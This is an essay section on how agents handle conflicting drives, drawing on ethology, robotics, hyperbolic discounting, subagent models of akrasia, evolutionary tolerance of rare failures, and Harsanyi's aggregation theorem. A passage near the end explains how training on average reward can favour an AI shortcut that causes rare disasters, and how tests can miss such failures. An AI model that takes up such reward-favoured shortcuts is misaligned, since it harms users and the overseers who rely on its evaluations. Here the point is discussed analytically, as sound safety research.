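Animals also have better ways to deal with mixed motives. *Toward an architecture of attachment disorganization* recounts two examples from the ethologist Robert Hinde. When a male chaffinch is both attracted to a female and afraid of her, he mates first and then flees, giving the call he uses for a flying predator. A Canada goose that is both angry and afraid makes threats, a compromise between attacking and running away.

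An animal with two conflicting motives sometimes does something that serves neither, which biologists call displacement activity. A nesting bird that is driven both to stay on its eggs and to flee danger may start to preen, and a male stickleback whose courtship is going badly may fan water as if tending eggs.

One explanation of displacement activity is that two equally strong drives cancel each other out and release a third that either would normally suppress. Suppose a bird's brooding and escape drives each have an output equal to their own strength minus the other's, or zero if the result is negative, and its preening drive has an output of 2 minus their combined output. If escape has a strength of 8 and brooding 5, escape has an output of 3 and suppresses preening. If both have a strength of 5, neither has any output and the bird preens. The explanation therefore predicts displacement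 activity, in this case preening, when the two drives are nearly equal.

*Computational animal welfare* proposes a different mechanism, in which a drive may tire after staying in control for a long time without being satisfied. An irrelevant drive can then take over briefly until the first recovers. This predicts long bouts of the same unsuccessful behaviour with short interruptions between them, a pattern researchers have observed in primates and honeybees. Both mechanisms could be at work, since this one requires only a persistent need, not the balanced conflict that the other depends on.

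Displacement activity, such as scratching at a tense moment, may also be less wasteful than it looks. According to *Appeasement function of displacement behaviours?*, macaques are less likely to attack another macaque that does it. The behaviour could therefore have begun as a by-product of conflict between goals and later become a useful signal.

Robots can get stuck for similar reasons. In Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, a robot crosses a grid using two programs. A local controller judges the next step from what the sensors have just detected, and a global planner works out the cost of the whole route. If the controller prefers a short cut across slightly risky ground and the planner prefers a detour, a robot that obeys whichever program reported last will start on one route, turn back and start on the other. (This differs from the learner that waits for ever, whose arbiter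 chooses the same bad action every time.)

To fix this, Howard first combines the two estimates into one cost, α*c*<sub>global</sub> + (1 − α)*c*<sub>local</sub>, where α is the weight on the planner and rises near hazards. Suppose the controller estimates a cost of 4 for the short cut and 6 for the detour, while the planner estimates 10 and 7. With α = 0.5, the short cut costs 7 and the detour 6.5, so the robot takes the detour. But the two costs are equal at α = 0.4, so the robot would waver again if α drifted back and forth across that value. Howard therefore makes the robot keep to its choice for several steps, and switch only for a clear gain or to avoid a danger.

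The remedy makes sense, and it resembles how mutual inhibition keeps a feeding animal at its food. But Howard only illustrates this failure; his numerical experiments concern a different one, in which robots learn to avoid safe places.

### Preferences that change with time

A person's preferences today can also conflict with the ones they will have next week. The psychiatrist George Ainslie set out to explain such reversals. If a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away is worth *A*/(1 + *D*), someone offered 50 in ten days or 100 in fifteen plans to wait for the 100, because it is worth 6.25 now and the 50 is worth 4.55. On day six both are worth 10, and after that the person prefers the 50, including on day ten, when they can take it.

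This doesn't happen to someone who discounts by the same proportion every day. If each day of delay removes a tenth of a reward's value, the five extra days always multiply the value of the 100 by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so it counts as 59 against 50 however near the two rewards are.

The flip becomes an uncoordinated conflict when the person acts on both preferences. They might pay a small fee on the first day to reserve the 100, then another on day ten to cancel it and take the 50. They would end up with 50 minus two fees, which is worse than waiting for the 100 or planning to take the 50 all along.

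Ainslie proposes thinking of a person as a series of selves, one for each moment, who can't force one another to keep to a plan. They bargain through personal rules, such as never drinking before dinner. Today's self would prefer to take the small reward and have all the later selves wait. But if a lapse today makes later lapses more likely, it puts more than one reward at stake.

Suppose that every other day someone can choose between 60 at once and 100 the next day. If they consider only today's choice, they take the 60, because 100 tomorrow is worth only 50 to them now. If they expect today's choice to decide the next three as well, always taking the 60 is worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6, and always waiting is worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2. Waiting is then worth more, but only while they believe that one lapse would lead to others. "Just this once" is such an effective excuse because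 accepting it means giving up that belief.

Rules are much weaker against strong temptations. If the choice between a reward of 50 now and 100 in five days came up every ten days, a rule would have to cover more than a thousand choices to make waiting more attractive.

Animal experiments support parts of this theory. In 1974, Ainslie offered pigeons a little grain at once if they pecked a key, or more grain a few seconds later if they didn't. Most pecked almost every time. But when an earlier peck at another key would remove the temptation, three of the ten birds regularly made that peck. In 2003, Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats were more willing to wait for a larger drink of sugar water when a single choice determined three deliveries in a row.

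So preferences reverse, an animal can act in advance against its own later preference, and grouping choices together favours patience. None of this requires bargaining between selves. The rats didn't need a personal rule, because the apparatus grouped the choices for them. Experiments on pigeons and rats can't settle whether people keep to their rules because they treat each lapse as a precedent.

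### Learning to win

Arbitration can also fail because a part learns to exploit it. Suppose the highest bidder controls the body, bidding carries no penalty, and each part learns from the rewards it receives. Hunger's need is 6 and thirst's is 4, but bids can go up to 10. Each part would gain from bidding above its need, and once both always bid 10, their bids no longer reflect their needs.

Making the winner give up as much as the runner-up bid could prevent this exaggeration. Thirst could still win by bidding 10 against a bid of 6, but it would give up 6 for something worth 4 to it. The cap on resources that Alonso and colleagues derived would also remove the incentive to exaggerate. A part might instead learn to avoid the contest, for example by getting the animal to drink before it sees food.

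There is little evidence that parts of a brain do either. The online post *Compromising with Compulsion* suggests that a neglected subagent raises its bid until it wins at a bad moment. If a rival raises its bid to block the first, neither wins and the whole auction stalls, which the person might feel as anxiety or depression. The post calls itself "highly speculative" and relies on anecdotes. Its central mechanism doesn't require strategy anyway, since hunger also grows with neglect and involves no strategy.

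The philosopher David Pears went further, arguing that an irrational part of the mind can plan, and may deliberately keep a person from acting on their belief that a course of action is irrational. Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, points out that this is circular. Pears identifies the irrational part by the fact that this cautionary belief fails to have its normal effect, but he also says that the part causes the failure. The part would then have to exist before the event that brings it into existence. This is a good objection to Pears, but it doesn't apply to a subagent that researchers could identify another way, such as by its circuits.

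### Conflicts too rare to learn from

Learning and selection can improve how an agent handles a conflict only if the conflict occurs. Suppose each encounter with a conflict removes a tenth of the remaining error in an animal's response to it. Over 5,000 decisions, a conflict that arises once in 100 decisions occurs about 50 times, which leaves 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, of the original error. One that arises once in 5,000 decisions occurs about once, which leaves 90 per cent.

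A driver visiting a country where people drive on the other side of the road may pull the wrong way in an emergency, according to a 2010 review by Redgrave and colleagues quoted in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. The driver's habits and intentions rarely conflict so sharply at home. But Redgrave and colleagues attribute the mistake to urgency, since habits act faster than deliberation, so the example doesn't show how much the rarity of the conflict contributes.

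Conflict between the hands raises the same difficulty. About one baby in 4,000 is born without all or part of the corpus callosum, and these people almost never develop an alien hand, though AM is an exception. People born this way have had a lifetime to learn to coordinate two poorly connected hemispheres, whereas a stroke patient has had no practice. But they also seem to have other fibres that make up for the missing ones, and this may matter more than practice. An experiment to test the effect of rarity would have to vary how often a conflict occurs while keeping its urgency and the wiring the same.

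### Why people don't do what they think best

When people freely do one thing while judging that another would be better, philosophers call it weakness of will, or akrasia. For example, a bored person picks up their phone even though they think letting their mind wander would do them more good.

In Sotala's account, this is a disagreement between subagents. The person says "I know I should stop", but only some subsystems have reached that conclusion. The others often have some reason to remain unconvinced, since the phone has been interesting many times, while the benefits of daydreaming are distant and uncertain. Sometimes the phone is the better choice, because it turns up a useful article or distracts the person from something painful.

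Sotala thinks a person adopts a new behaviour if their mind as a whole is confident enough that it is better, no heavily weighted subagent blocks it, and they have enough slack to try it. Each subagent's bid is the probability it assigns to an outcome multiplied by a weight for how important that outcome is. If a planning subagent with a weight of 1 is 90 per cent sure that a change would help, it bids 0.9. If another subagent with a weight of 5 sees a 30 per cent chance of disaster, it bids 1.5, and the old behaviour continues.

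He calls subagents of this second kind "protectors", a term from a school of psychotherapy called Internal Family Systems. They try to keep anything that once turned out terribly from happening again. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that refusing a request was dangerous. As an adult, Eric agrees to so much that he has no time for himself. Because refusing still feels unsafe, he develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When this isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for saying no.

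These layers of patches are the first of Sotala's two proposed sources of coherence. Each layer deals with the damage from the one below, and for most people the result works tolerably well. The arrangement can break down when life changes or when almost every mistake brings punishment, because one protector then sets off another until the person can no longer plan.

The second source is reprocessing memories. If Eric recalls what happened when he refused requests as a child, and realises he no longer lives with the people who punished him, the first protector can relax and the others lose their purpose. This removes a cause of the conflict, whereas another patch would only manage its effects.

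A reader who commented on the post doubted that reprocessing is a general solution. A rabbit that once nearly died in an open field may gradually lose its fear after crossing safe fields, without reinterpreting the memory. Another reader replied that researchers first discovered memory reconsolidation in rats. In reconsolidation, a recalled memory becomes open to change. The rat finding shows that an animal can alter a memory without language, but it doesn't show that protectors, if they exist, relax this way.

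Sotala's account also comes close to denying that weakness of will exists. If the mind as a whole judges the old habit better, then a person who picks up the phone is acting on that judgment, and is mistaken only in thinking that "I know I should stop" expresses the judgment of the whole mind. This may be true in some cases. But without a way to measure the subagents' bids in advance, we can explain any lapse afterward by saying that the unconvinced subagents must have bid more.

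Henden argues that weakness of will doesn't require a divided mind. He is replying partly to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that weakness of will involves a mental cause that doesn't justify its effect. Davidson illustrated this kind of cause with two people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes you to come in, but it isn't your reason for coming in. Davidson concluded that an irrational mind must contain similarly separate parts. Henden answers that my wish can cause your visit without being your reason for it because the wish acts indirectly, through the flower. He argues that a desire for another drink can also act indirectly within one undivided mind, by leading the drinker to ignore the principle that one should do what one judges best.

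He describes three ordinary mechanisms that could give a desire more force than the person thinks it deserves. An attractive feature, such as the calming effect of wine, may capture the person's attention. A reward may be close in time, as in Ainslie's examples, although Henden warns that someone who now judges the nearer reward to be better has changed their mind and isn't acting against their judgement. Or giving in may relieve the discomfort of the conflict, as when a smoker trying to quit accepts one cigarette to end the tension.

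These mechanisms explain a single drink or cigarette at least as well as subagents do, and with fewer assumptions. Sotala's account is better only if the same part lasts from one occasion to the next and finds new ways to get what it seeks. If Eric's exhaustion were treated and he then started falling ill before every meeting, a lasting protector would explain this better than a run of separate temptations. Eric is invented, so the prediction still needs testing on real people.

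## Does evolution tolerate rare catastrophic failures?

An animal that dies in its first serious conflict between drives can't learn from it. Natural selection might still remove the failure over many generations, if animals less prone to it leave more offspring. But a trait that occasionally kills can spread if it helps animals reproduce enough the rest of the time, and some failures are too rare for selection to remove even when they bring no benefit. Selection acts much more strongly against disasters that strike a whole lineage at once, provided a safer lineage still exists when they happen.

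### One death at a time

Suppose a trait raises the number of young an animal has by a fraction *b*, but has a probability *p* of killing the animal before it breeds. On average, carriers leave (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*) times as many young as non-carriers. The trait spreads if this is greater than 1, that is, if *b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a 1 per cent chance of death, a benefit of just over 1 per cent is enough. With a benefit of 5 per cent, carriers leave 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04 times as many young as non-carriers, so the trait spreads although it kills one carrier in a hundred.

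The 1.04 is an arithmetic mean over all carriers, which is the right measure here because the deaths are independent. Among a million carriers, very close to 10,000 die in every generation, so the lineage grows steadily even though each animal's fate is uncertain.

Selection can still favour caution about individual risks. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha, 2011) considers an animal that can have 5 units of food for certain or take an even chance of 1 or 9. Both options average 5 units, but each extra unit of food may add fewer young than the one before. If the number of young were the square root of the food, the safe option would produce 2.24 young and the gamble would average (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Selection would then favour the safe option because it produces more young on average.

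### A bad year for everyone

Suppose that the deaths all come together. In 99 years out of 100 the trait gives its 5 per cent benefit and harms nobody, but in the other year it leaves only one carrier in a thousand alive. Animals without the trait replace themselves exactly every year. The arithmetic mean of the carriers' yearly growth factor is still 1.04, yet they die out. In a typical century, 99 good years multiply their number by about 125 and one bad year divides it by 1,000, which leaves about an eighth of them.

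A lineage's long-run growth depends on its geometric mean fitness because growth compounds across generations, as *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains. If growth is *l*₁ with probability *p*₁ and *l*₂ with probability *p*₂, the logarithm of the geometric mean is *p*₁ log *l*₁ + *p*₂ log *l*₂. For a lineage that each year has a 99% chance of growing by 5% and a 1% chance of falling to a thousandth of its size, this is 0.99 × ln 1.05 + 0.01 × ln 0.001 = 0.048 − 0.069, or about −0.02, so the lineage shrinks by about 2% a year in the long run.

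The arithmetic mean is misleading because lucky lineages dominate it. A lineage has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without a disaster, and those that do grow 131-fold. Average growth across all lineages is about 48-fold, and almost all of it comes from the lineages that were spared.

Even a shared disaster has to be very severe to stop this trait. If one in a hundred carriers survived the bad year instead of one in a thousand, log growth would be about +0.002 a year and the trait would slowly spread.

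Economists have drawn the same contrast between risks that individuals run separately and risks they all share. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, modelled how attitudes to risk evolve and found that selection favours less aversion to separate risks than to shared ones. According to Heller and Nehama, a lineage grows fastest in the long run if its members value the outcomes of separate risks in proportion to their size and the outcomes of shared risks by their logarithm.

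Some organisms do protect themselves against shared disasters. Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging when it lowers the arithmetic mean of fitness across generations but raises the geometric mean. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* gives the example of desert plants whose seeds germinate in different years. Suppose a germinating seed yields three seeds in a good year and none in a drought, and one year in ten is a drought. If every seed germinates at once, the arithmetic mean of annual growth is 2.7, but the first drought ends the lineage. If a tenth of the seeds stay dormant, the lineage multiplies by 2.8 in a good year and by 0.1 in a drought. The arithmetic mean falls to 2.53, but the geometric mean rises from zero to 2.0.

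Bet-hedging has also evolved in the laboratory. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* describes an experiment by Beaumont and colleagues in which two strains that switch randomly between forms arose from scratch and displaced strains that didn't switch. The experimenters attributed this to their set-up, which favoured new forms and repeatedly cut the population to a small size. According to the review, this explanation is likely but unproven.

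Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby (*Courting disaster*, 2014) found in their models that rapid diversification is most beneficial when one disaster hits a large part of the population, especially if the population is small and disasters are frequent. If disasters tend to occur several in a row, slower diversification does better, because the survivors of one disaster are already suited to the next.

But a high geometric mean doesn't guarantee survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of whole individuals, which can reach zero. In some runs, they held the geometric mean at 0.95, so every population would eventually die out. The share still alive after 100 generations varied, and populations with more variable growth lasted longer. When they simulated animals that divide their young between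 a safe, poor habitat and a rich, risky one, the best division depended on how many generations they counted. So there may be no strategy that is safest over every period.

Selection also can't favor cautious lineages that have already died out. The online post *Fruit of Preterition* imagines tribes that can live in gardens, where they multiply tenfold in 99 generations out of 100 and die out in the other, or on a heath, where they always multiply by 1.1. Only the tribes on the heath survive in the long run. But if both types competed for the same limited space, the ratio of garden to heath tribes would grow 9.1-fold each generation and nearly four-billion-fold in ten, so the garden type would probably eliminate the heath type long before the first disaster. To survive that long, the safer lineage needs a refuge or a much smaller disadvantage in ordinary generations.

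### Failures too rare to remove

Even a purely harmful trait can persist if the harm is rare enough. Some animals leave more young than others by luck, so gene frequencies change randomly from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. Its strength depends on the effective population size, *N*, the size of an idealised population whose gene frequencies would drift as much as the real one's.

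Selection can't reliably remove a harmful variant unless its disadvantage exceeds the strength of drift. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* gives this strength as 1/*N* for organisms with one copy of each gene, where *N* is the effective population size. For animals, which have two copies, it is 1/(2*N*). With *N* = 10,000, selection therefore barely acts against a variant that kills fewer than one carrier in 20,000. Keller (2018), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on Genetic and Environmental Risk Factors for Psychiatric Disorders*, uses the same limit for ancestral humans, 0.005 per cent, and estimates that selection clearly dominates only above 0.075 per cent.

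The limit is gradual. Suppose that each copy of a new mutation adds a risk of death *p*. By Motoo Kimura's standard formula, its chance of spreading to the whole population, relative to that of a harmless mutation, is *x*/(e<sup>*x*</sup> − 1), where *x* = 4*Np*. With *N* = 10,000 this gives:

| Added risk of death per copy | Chance of spreading to everyone, relative to a harmless mutation |
|---|---|
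| 1 in 200,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 2,000 | less than 0.00001% |

The same limit applies to repairs. As selection makes a failure rarer, each further improvement brings less benefit, until the benefit is too small for selection to overcome genetic drift. This may explain why animals still make errors when they copy their DNA. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates are a hundred to a thousand times lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates, which fits the theory. The evidence that population size explains the differences among mammals is weaker.

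Failures late in life are also hard for evolution to remove, because few animals live long enough to suffer them. According to *Longevity and the drift barrier*, a harmful mutation that acts only after a certain age has almost no effect on which animals leave descendants, even if it is lethal.

Many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. If every animal in a population had 1,000 separate faults, each with a one in 20,000 chance of killing it, about 5 per cent would die of one of them. Selection could do little about any single fault. But it would strongly favour a general safeguard that prevented half of these deaths, because saving about 2.5 per cent of the animals is a benefit 500 times the limit below which selection has little effect.

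Conflict between an animal's parts can persist for the same reason. *Fruit of Preterition* gives a simple model in which a part gains an advantage *s* but lowers the whole's fitness by *rs*. The conflict lasts if *s* is large enough for selection among the parts to favor it, but *rs* is too small for selection among the wholes to remove it. This requires 1/*N*<sub>parts</sub> ≤ *s* ≤ 1/(*rN*<sub>wholes</sub>). With a million parts, 10,000 wholes and *r* = 2, *s* can be anywhere from one in a million to one in 20,000. The post also suggests that lineages benefit from leaving some conflict in place, because it supplies variation for selection to work on. That may be true, but drift would preserve these small conflicts even if they weren't useful.

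### Why alarms go off too often

Alarm responses such as fear, pain and vomiting are safeguards of this general kind. Each protects against many dangers and often starts when there is no danger. Nesse (2018) argues in *The smoke detector principle* that a well-designed alarm would produce such false alarms. Fleeing from a noise uses a little energy, while ignoring a lion can get an animal killed.

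Let *C*<sub>R</sub> be the harm an animal suffers by responding, *C*<sub>D</sub> the harm it suffers by not responding to a real danger, and *p*<sub>D</sub> the probability that the danger is real. If responding gives complete protection, the animal should respond whenever *p*<sub>D</sub> > *C*<sub>R</sub>/*C*<sub>D</sub>. In Nesse's example, fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1 per cent chance of coming from a lion.

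Nesse's conclusion that 99 per cent of these responses will be false alarms is true only of noises right at the threshold. If an animal heard equal numbers of noises with a 1, 10 and 50 per cent chance of being a lion, it should flee from all of them, and about 80 per cent of its flights would be unnecessary. Protection is also rarely complete. If flight worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 2 per cent.

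The principle explains why doctors can usually suppress a cough or fever safely but occasionally cause a disaster by doing so. After surgery, for example, a patient who takes too much cough medicine may get pneumonia.

But an alarm tuned by selection protects only against dangers that ancestors met often enough. The formula also compares average losses, so it doesn't give dangers to the whole lineage the extra weight they should have.

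### Living near a cliff

A failure can also persist when it is common enough for selection to act on. In the cliff-edge model, fitness rises as some trait increases, then drops sharply past a threshold. Nesse points out in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that breeders have made racehorses faster by selecting for longer, thinner and lighter leg bones, which are also more likely to break. Because individuals vary around the average, a population whose average is close to the best value will always have some members past the threshold. If the average were low enough to protect those members, all the others would lose some of the trait's benefit.

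Birth is a good example because researchers can measure the trait involved, the baby's size. Bigger babies tend to be healthier, until they are too big for the mother's pelvis. *Humans are not unique* uses the model to explain why obstructed labour persists despite the harm it causes, and suggests that the model might also apply to other mammals.

Nesse (2004), in *Cliff-edged fitness functions and the persistence of schizophrenia*, applied the idea to schizophrenia, which is highly heritable and affects a little under 1 per cent of people, even though they have fewer than half as many children as others. He suggested that recent selection for social abilities had pushed the average person close to a threshold beyond which the mind fails catastrophically, and that a few people cross it.

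Mitteroecker and Merola (2024) modelled this mathematically in *The cliff edge model of the evolution of schizophrenia*. In their model, a very weak benefit is enough to explain how common the illness is. According to *Schizophrenia Is the Price We Pay for Minds Poised Near the Edge*, if 1 per cent of people are over the edge and lose half their fitness, fitness has to rise by only 1.35 per cent for each standard deviation of the trait below the edge. This is less than a tenth of the average strength of selection measured on other animal traits.

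The number comes from a short calculation. If the trait follows a normal distribution, the edge lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average, where the height of the curve is 0.0267. Raising everyone's trait by a small fraction *d* of a standard deviation pushes an extra 0.0267*d* of the population over the edge. Each of them loses half their fitness, for a total loss of about 0.0133*d*. The average stops moving when everyone else's gain equals this loss, which happens at a gain of about 1.3 per cent per standard deviation. If falling over the edge were always fatal and the benefit stayed the same, the average would settle a little further from the edge, but nearly 0.5 per cent of people would still die of it.

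### Does schizophrenia fit the model?

The model predicts that healthy people with a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia have slightly more children. Lawn, Sallis and colleagues tested this in *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* (2019), using data on more than 300,000 people in Britain, very few of whom had the illness. Doubling the genetic odds of schizophrenia was associated with 0.003 more children (95 per cent confidence interval −0.003 to 0.009) and slightly more sexual partners. The researchers concluded that the genetic risk gives no fitness advantage.

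Their data are too imprecise to rule out the advantage the model needs. In the model, an odds ratio of 1.69 corresponds to 0.2 standard deviations of the trait, so doubling the odds corresponds to about 0.26. People in the study had 1.8 children on average, so the predicted increase is 0.26 × 0.0135 × 1.8, or about 0.006 children. This is twice the estimate but well inside the confidence interval. Another 2019 analysis, by Escott-Price and colleagues, found that people at higher genetic risk had slightly more children, though the researchers thought the effect was too small to explain why schizophrenia persists. Family sizes in modern Britain are also a poor guide to fitness in the distant past.

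Family studies are less favourable to the model. *Interrogating the Evolutionary Paradox of Schizophrenia* reports that relatives of patients don't have enough extra children to make up for the patients' lower fertility. But relatives often share a difficult environment as well as genes, which could hide a small genetic benefit.

A stronger objection is that the model may not be needed. If the variants brought no benefit, selection would halve the prevalence of schizophrenia in roughly 180 generations, except that new mutations replace the variants it removes. Thousands of variants affect the risk, so mutations at many places in the genome can add to it. Keller estimates a variant's disadvantage by multiplying the fitness lost to the illness (0.5), its prevalence (0.01) and the proportional increase in risk. A variant that raises a person's risk from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent has a disadvantage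 of 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, which equals the threshold of one in 20,000 below which chance outweighs selection.

This explanation also predicts that variants with large effects will be rare, and they are. Some studies found signs of past selection in favour of risk variants, which would support the cliff-edge model. But Keller notes that selection against harmful variants can leave similar traces, and that the signs disappeared when researchers corrected for this.

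Nesse himself has set aside the cliff-edge explanation of schizophrenia for now. In a comment on *The Evolutionary Genetics of Schizophrenia*, he says that it requires a specific trait whose benefits rise steeply and then collapse, and that he can't see one. In *Evolutionary psychiatry* (2023), he prefers the idea that a rapid shift to complex social life left the brain with new weaknesses, much as walking upright left people with bad backs and hernias. Schizophrenia therefore supports the cliff-edge model much less than obstructed labour does, for which both the trait and the cliff are known.

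### Selection can drive a population extinct

Drift and the cliff edge harm some members of a species, but selection can also destroy a whole population. Experiments on mosquitoes have shown this with a driving gene, engineered to pass to far more than half of a carrier's offspring. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, made one that disrupts *doublesex*, a gene mosquitoes need for normal sexual development. Females with one disrupted copy can breed, but females with two are sterile. According to the report of the *Second WIN International Conference*, the driving gene reached every mosquito in the cages within 7 to 11 generations. Egg production fell as it spread, until the populations collapsed.

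In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, researchers repeated the test with mosquitoes of mixed ages in cages large enough for more natural feeding and mating. The driving gene eliminated the populations within a year, and no resistance evolved.

An earlier driving gene aimed at another fertility gene had failed, spreading as predicted for four generations but declining by the eighth. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* explains that fully healthy mosquitoes with a resistant version of the target gene had appeared, and selection then favoured them. Resistance to the *doublesex* drive is much less likely, because the part of *doublesex* it targets is almost the same in all related mosquitoes. A mutation there that blocked the driving gene would probably also stop *doublesex* from working.

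Resistance would have been a great advantage in both cases, so the outcomes differed because of which mutations were available. Leigh compared the genes in a genome to a parliament, but the majority can stop a driver only if a suitable mutation arises in time. Wild populations are more likely to survive than caged ones because they are larger and survivors elsewhere can recolonise empty areas. The experiments show that selection on genes can cause extinction, but not how often it does so in nature.

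Even without a driving gene, a population can evolve towards extinction, a process biologists call evolutionary suicide. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists possible cases, including large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. Each may help individuals while making the species more likely to die out. In the model in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, evolution usually makes a population more stable but sometimes pushes it past the point of recovery. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of model, but few researchers have looked for it in real populations.

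Living species can make selection seem better at preventing extinction than it is, because the species that died out are missing from the sample. Suppose 500 species have a trait that benefits every carrier but gives the species a 1 per cent chance of extinction every thousand years, and another 500 species lack it. After half a million years, about three of the species with the trait would remain. Someone looking at the survivors might conclude that selection avoids such traits, even though it favoured this one in every species that had it. The effect would be weaker if species kept acquiring the trait. A lineage's long survival is therefore weak evidence that any of its traits evolved to prevent extinction.

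### Training on average reward

*Fruit of Preterition* compares natural selection to the training of neural networks, since both adjust very many variables and most small changes barely affect the result. Training that maximises average reward can tolerate rare disasters for the same reason that selection tolerates independent deaths. Suppose a shortcut gives an AI system an extra 0.01 of reward per task but causes a disaster, scored at −1,000, once in a million tasks. The disasters lower the average by only 0.001 per task, so training favours the shortcut.

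A larger penalty would help only if the disaster occurred during training, and with 100,000 training tasks there is a 90 per cent chance that it never would. Drift sets a similar limit for a different reason. In a large population the rare deaths do happen, but chance differences in reproduction swamp their effect.

Tests can also miss rare failures. It takes about three million tasks without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that failures happen less than once in a million tasks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce the unwanted behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of requests. This let them forecast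 failures at up to about a thousand times the scale of the test.

Adversarial training deals with rare failures by searching for inputs that cause them and then training on those inputs. If a search made the shortcut's disaster occur in one training task in a hundred, the disaster would lower the average reward by 10, a thousand times what the shortcut earns. Natural selection can't search for failures in advance, though parasites and predators can have a similar effect when they evolve to exploit a weakness.

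The search changes how often failures occur, so the number it finds doesn't show how common they will be in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates automated searches that try to bring out or amplify a failure from methods that estimate how common it is over a range of inputs. Adversarial training also offers little protection against failures that the search can't find, such as the first 0 from Demski and Garrabrant's program, which prints 1s for a very long time beforehand.

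## Can conflicting goals be merged into one utility function?

Arbitration, policing and natural selection can restrain the parts of an agent, but the parts keep their separate goals, so conflict can return when circumstances change. A more thorough solution would be to replace those goals with a single utility function that the whole agent maximises. Economists have studied this problem for decades, because a society that must choose one policy for people with different preferences is in much the same position as a mouse that is both hungry and thirsty.

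### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it meets three conditions. The conditions concern prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

1. Every member ranks prospects as expected utility theory requires.
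2. The group also ranks prospects as expected utility theory requires.
3. If every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one member also finds it better, the group finds it better too.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. An agent can compare any two prospects, and its preferences never form a cycle. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which one the agent prefers. No outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

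*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. The proof can be adapted to a mouse with two subagents, hunger and thirst, whose utilities depend only on food and only on drink, respectively. Each subagent's utility runs from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. The mouse's utility is 0 when both subagents get their worst option and 1 when both get their best. Let *w* be the mouse's utility when hunger gets its best option and thirst its worst, and *v* its utility in the opposite case.

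A meal worth 0.5 to hunger and 0 to thirst must be worth 0.5*w* to the mouse. To hunger, this meal is worth the same as an even chance of the best or worst food. The drink is the worst one either way, so the two options must also be worth the same to the mouse. By the same reasoning, a meal worth 0 to hunger and 0.75 to thirst is worth 0.75*v* to the mouse.

The remaining question is what the mouse's utility, *x*, should be for a meal worth 0.5 to hunger and 0.75 to thirst. Compare two gambles. The first gives an even chance of this meal or the worst food and drink. The second gives an even chance of the good food with the worst drink, or the good drink with the worst food. Hunger has the same chance of good food in both gambles, and thirst has the same chance of a good drink, so neither subagent has a preference between them. The mouse can't have one either. Its expected utilities for the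 two gambles must therefore be equal:

½*x* = ½(0.5*w*) + ½(0.75*v*), so *x* = 0.5*w* + 0.75*v*.

With *w* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.4, the meal is worth 0.6. The formula is a sum because the mouse may not care whether its subagents do well together or at different times, as long as each one's chances stay the same.

This proof assumes that any food can go with any drink. Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption without stating it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless in ethics, where a theory can cover imaginary cases. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit the group's preferences. That could easily happen with real subagents, since a mouse may never face many of the combinations that would determine the weights.

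The third condition also prevents negative weights. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Danan et al. distinguish it from a weaker condition, which only requires the group to be indifferent whenever all its members are. A group could meet the weaker condition while treating one member's gain as a loss.

Harsanyi wrote about societies, but *A fungibility theorem* argues similarly that a single agent with several values should maximise the expected value of a weighted sum of those values.

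### What the weighted sum leaves out

Harsanyi's theorem rules out a separate concern for equality. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about designing an AI to act on everyone's combined preferences, warns that such a concern can lead a group to choose an option that every member opposes. For example, suppose two subagents must choose between a guaranteed utility of 0.4 each and a coin toss that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each. But if the group adds up their utilities and subtracts half the gap between them, the guaranteed option scores 0.8 and the toss scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whoever wins, so the group chooses the guaranteed option.

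Some philosophers accept this result and reject the third condition instead. They think a group should respect unanimous preferences between outcomes that are sure to happen, but not always between gambles. The coin toss is sure to produce a loser, and the members agree to it only because neither knows who that will be.

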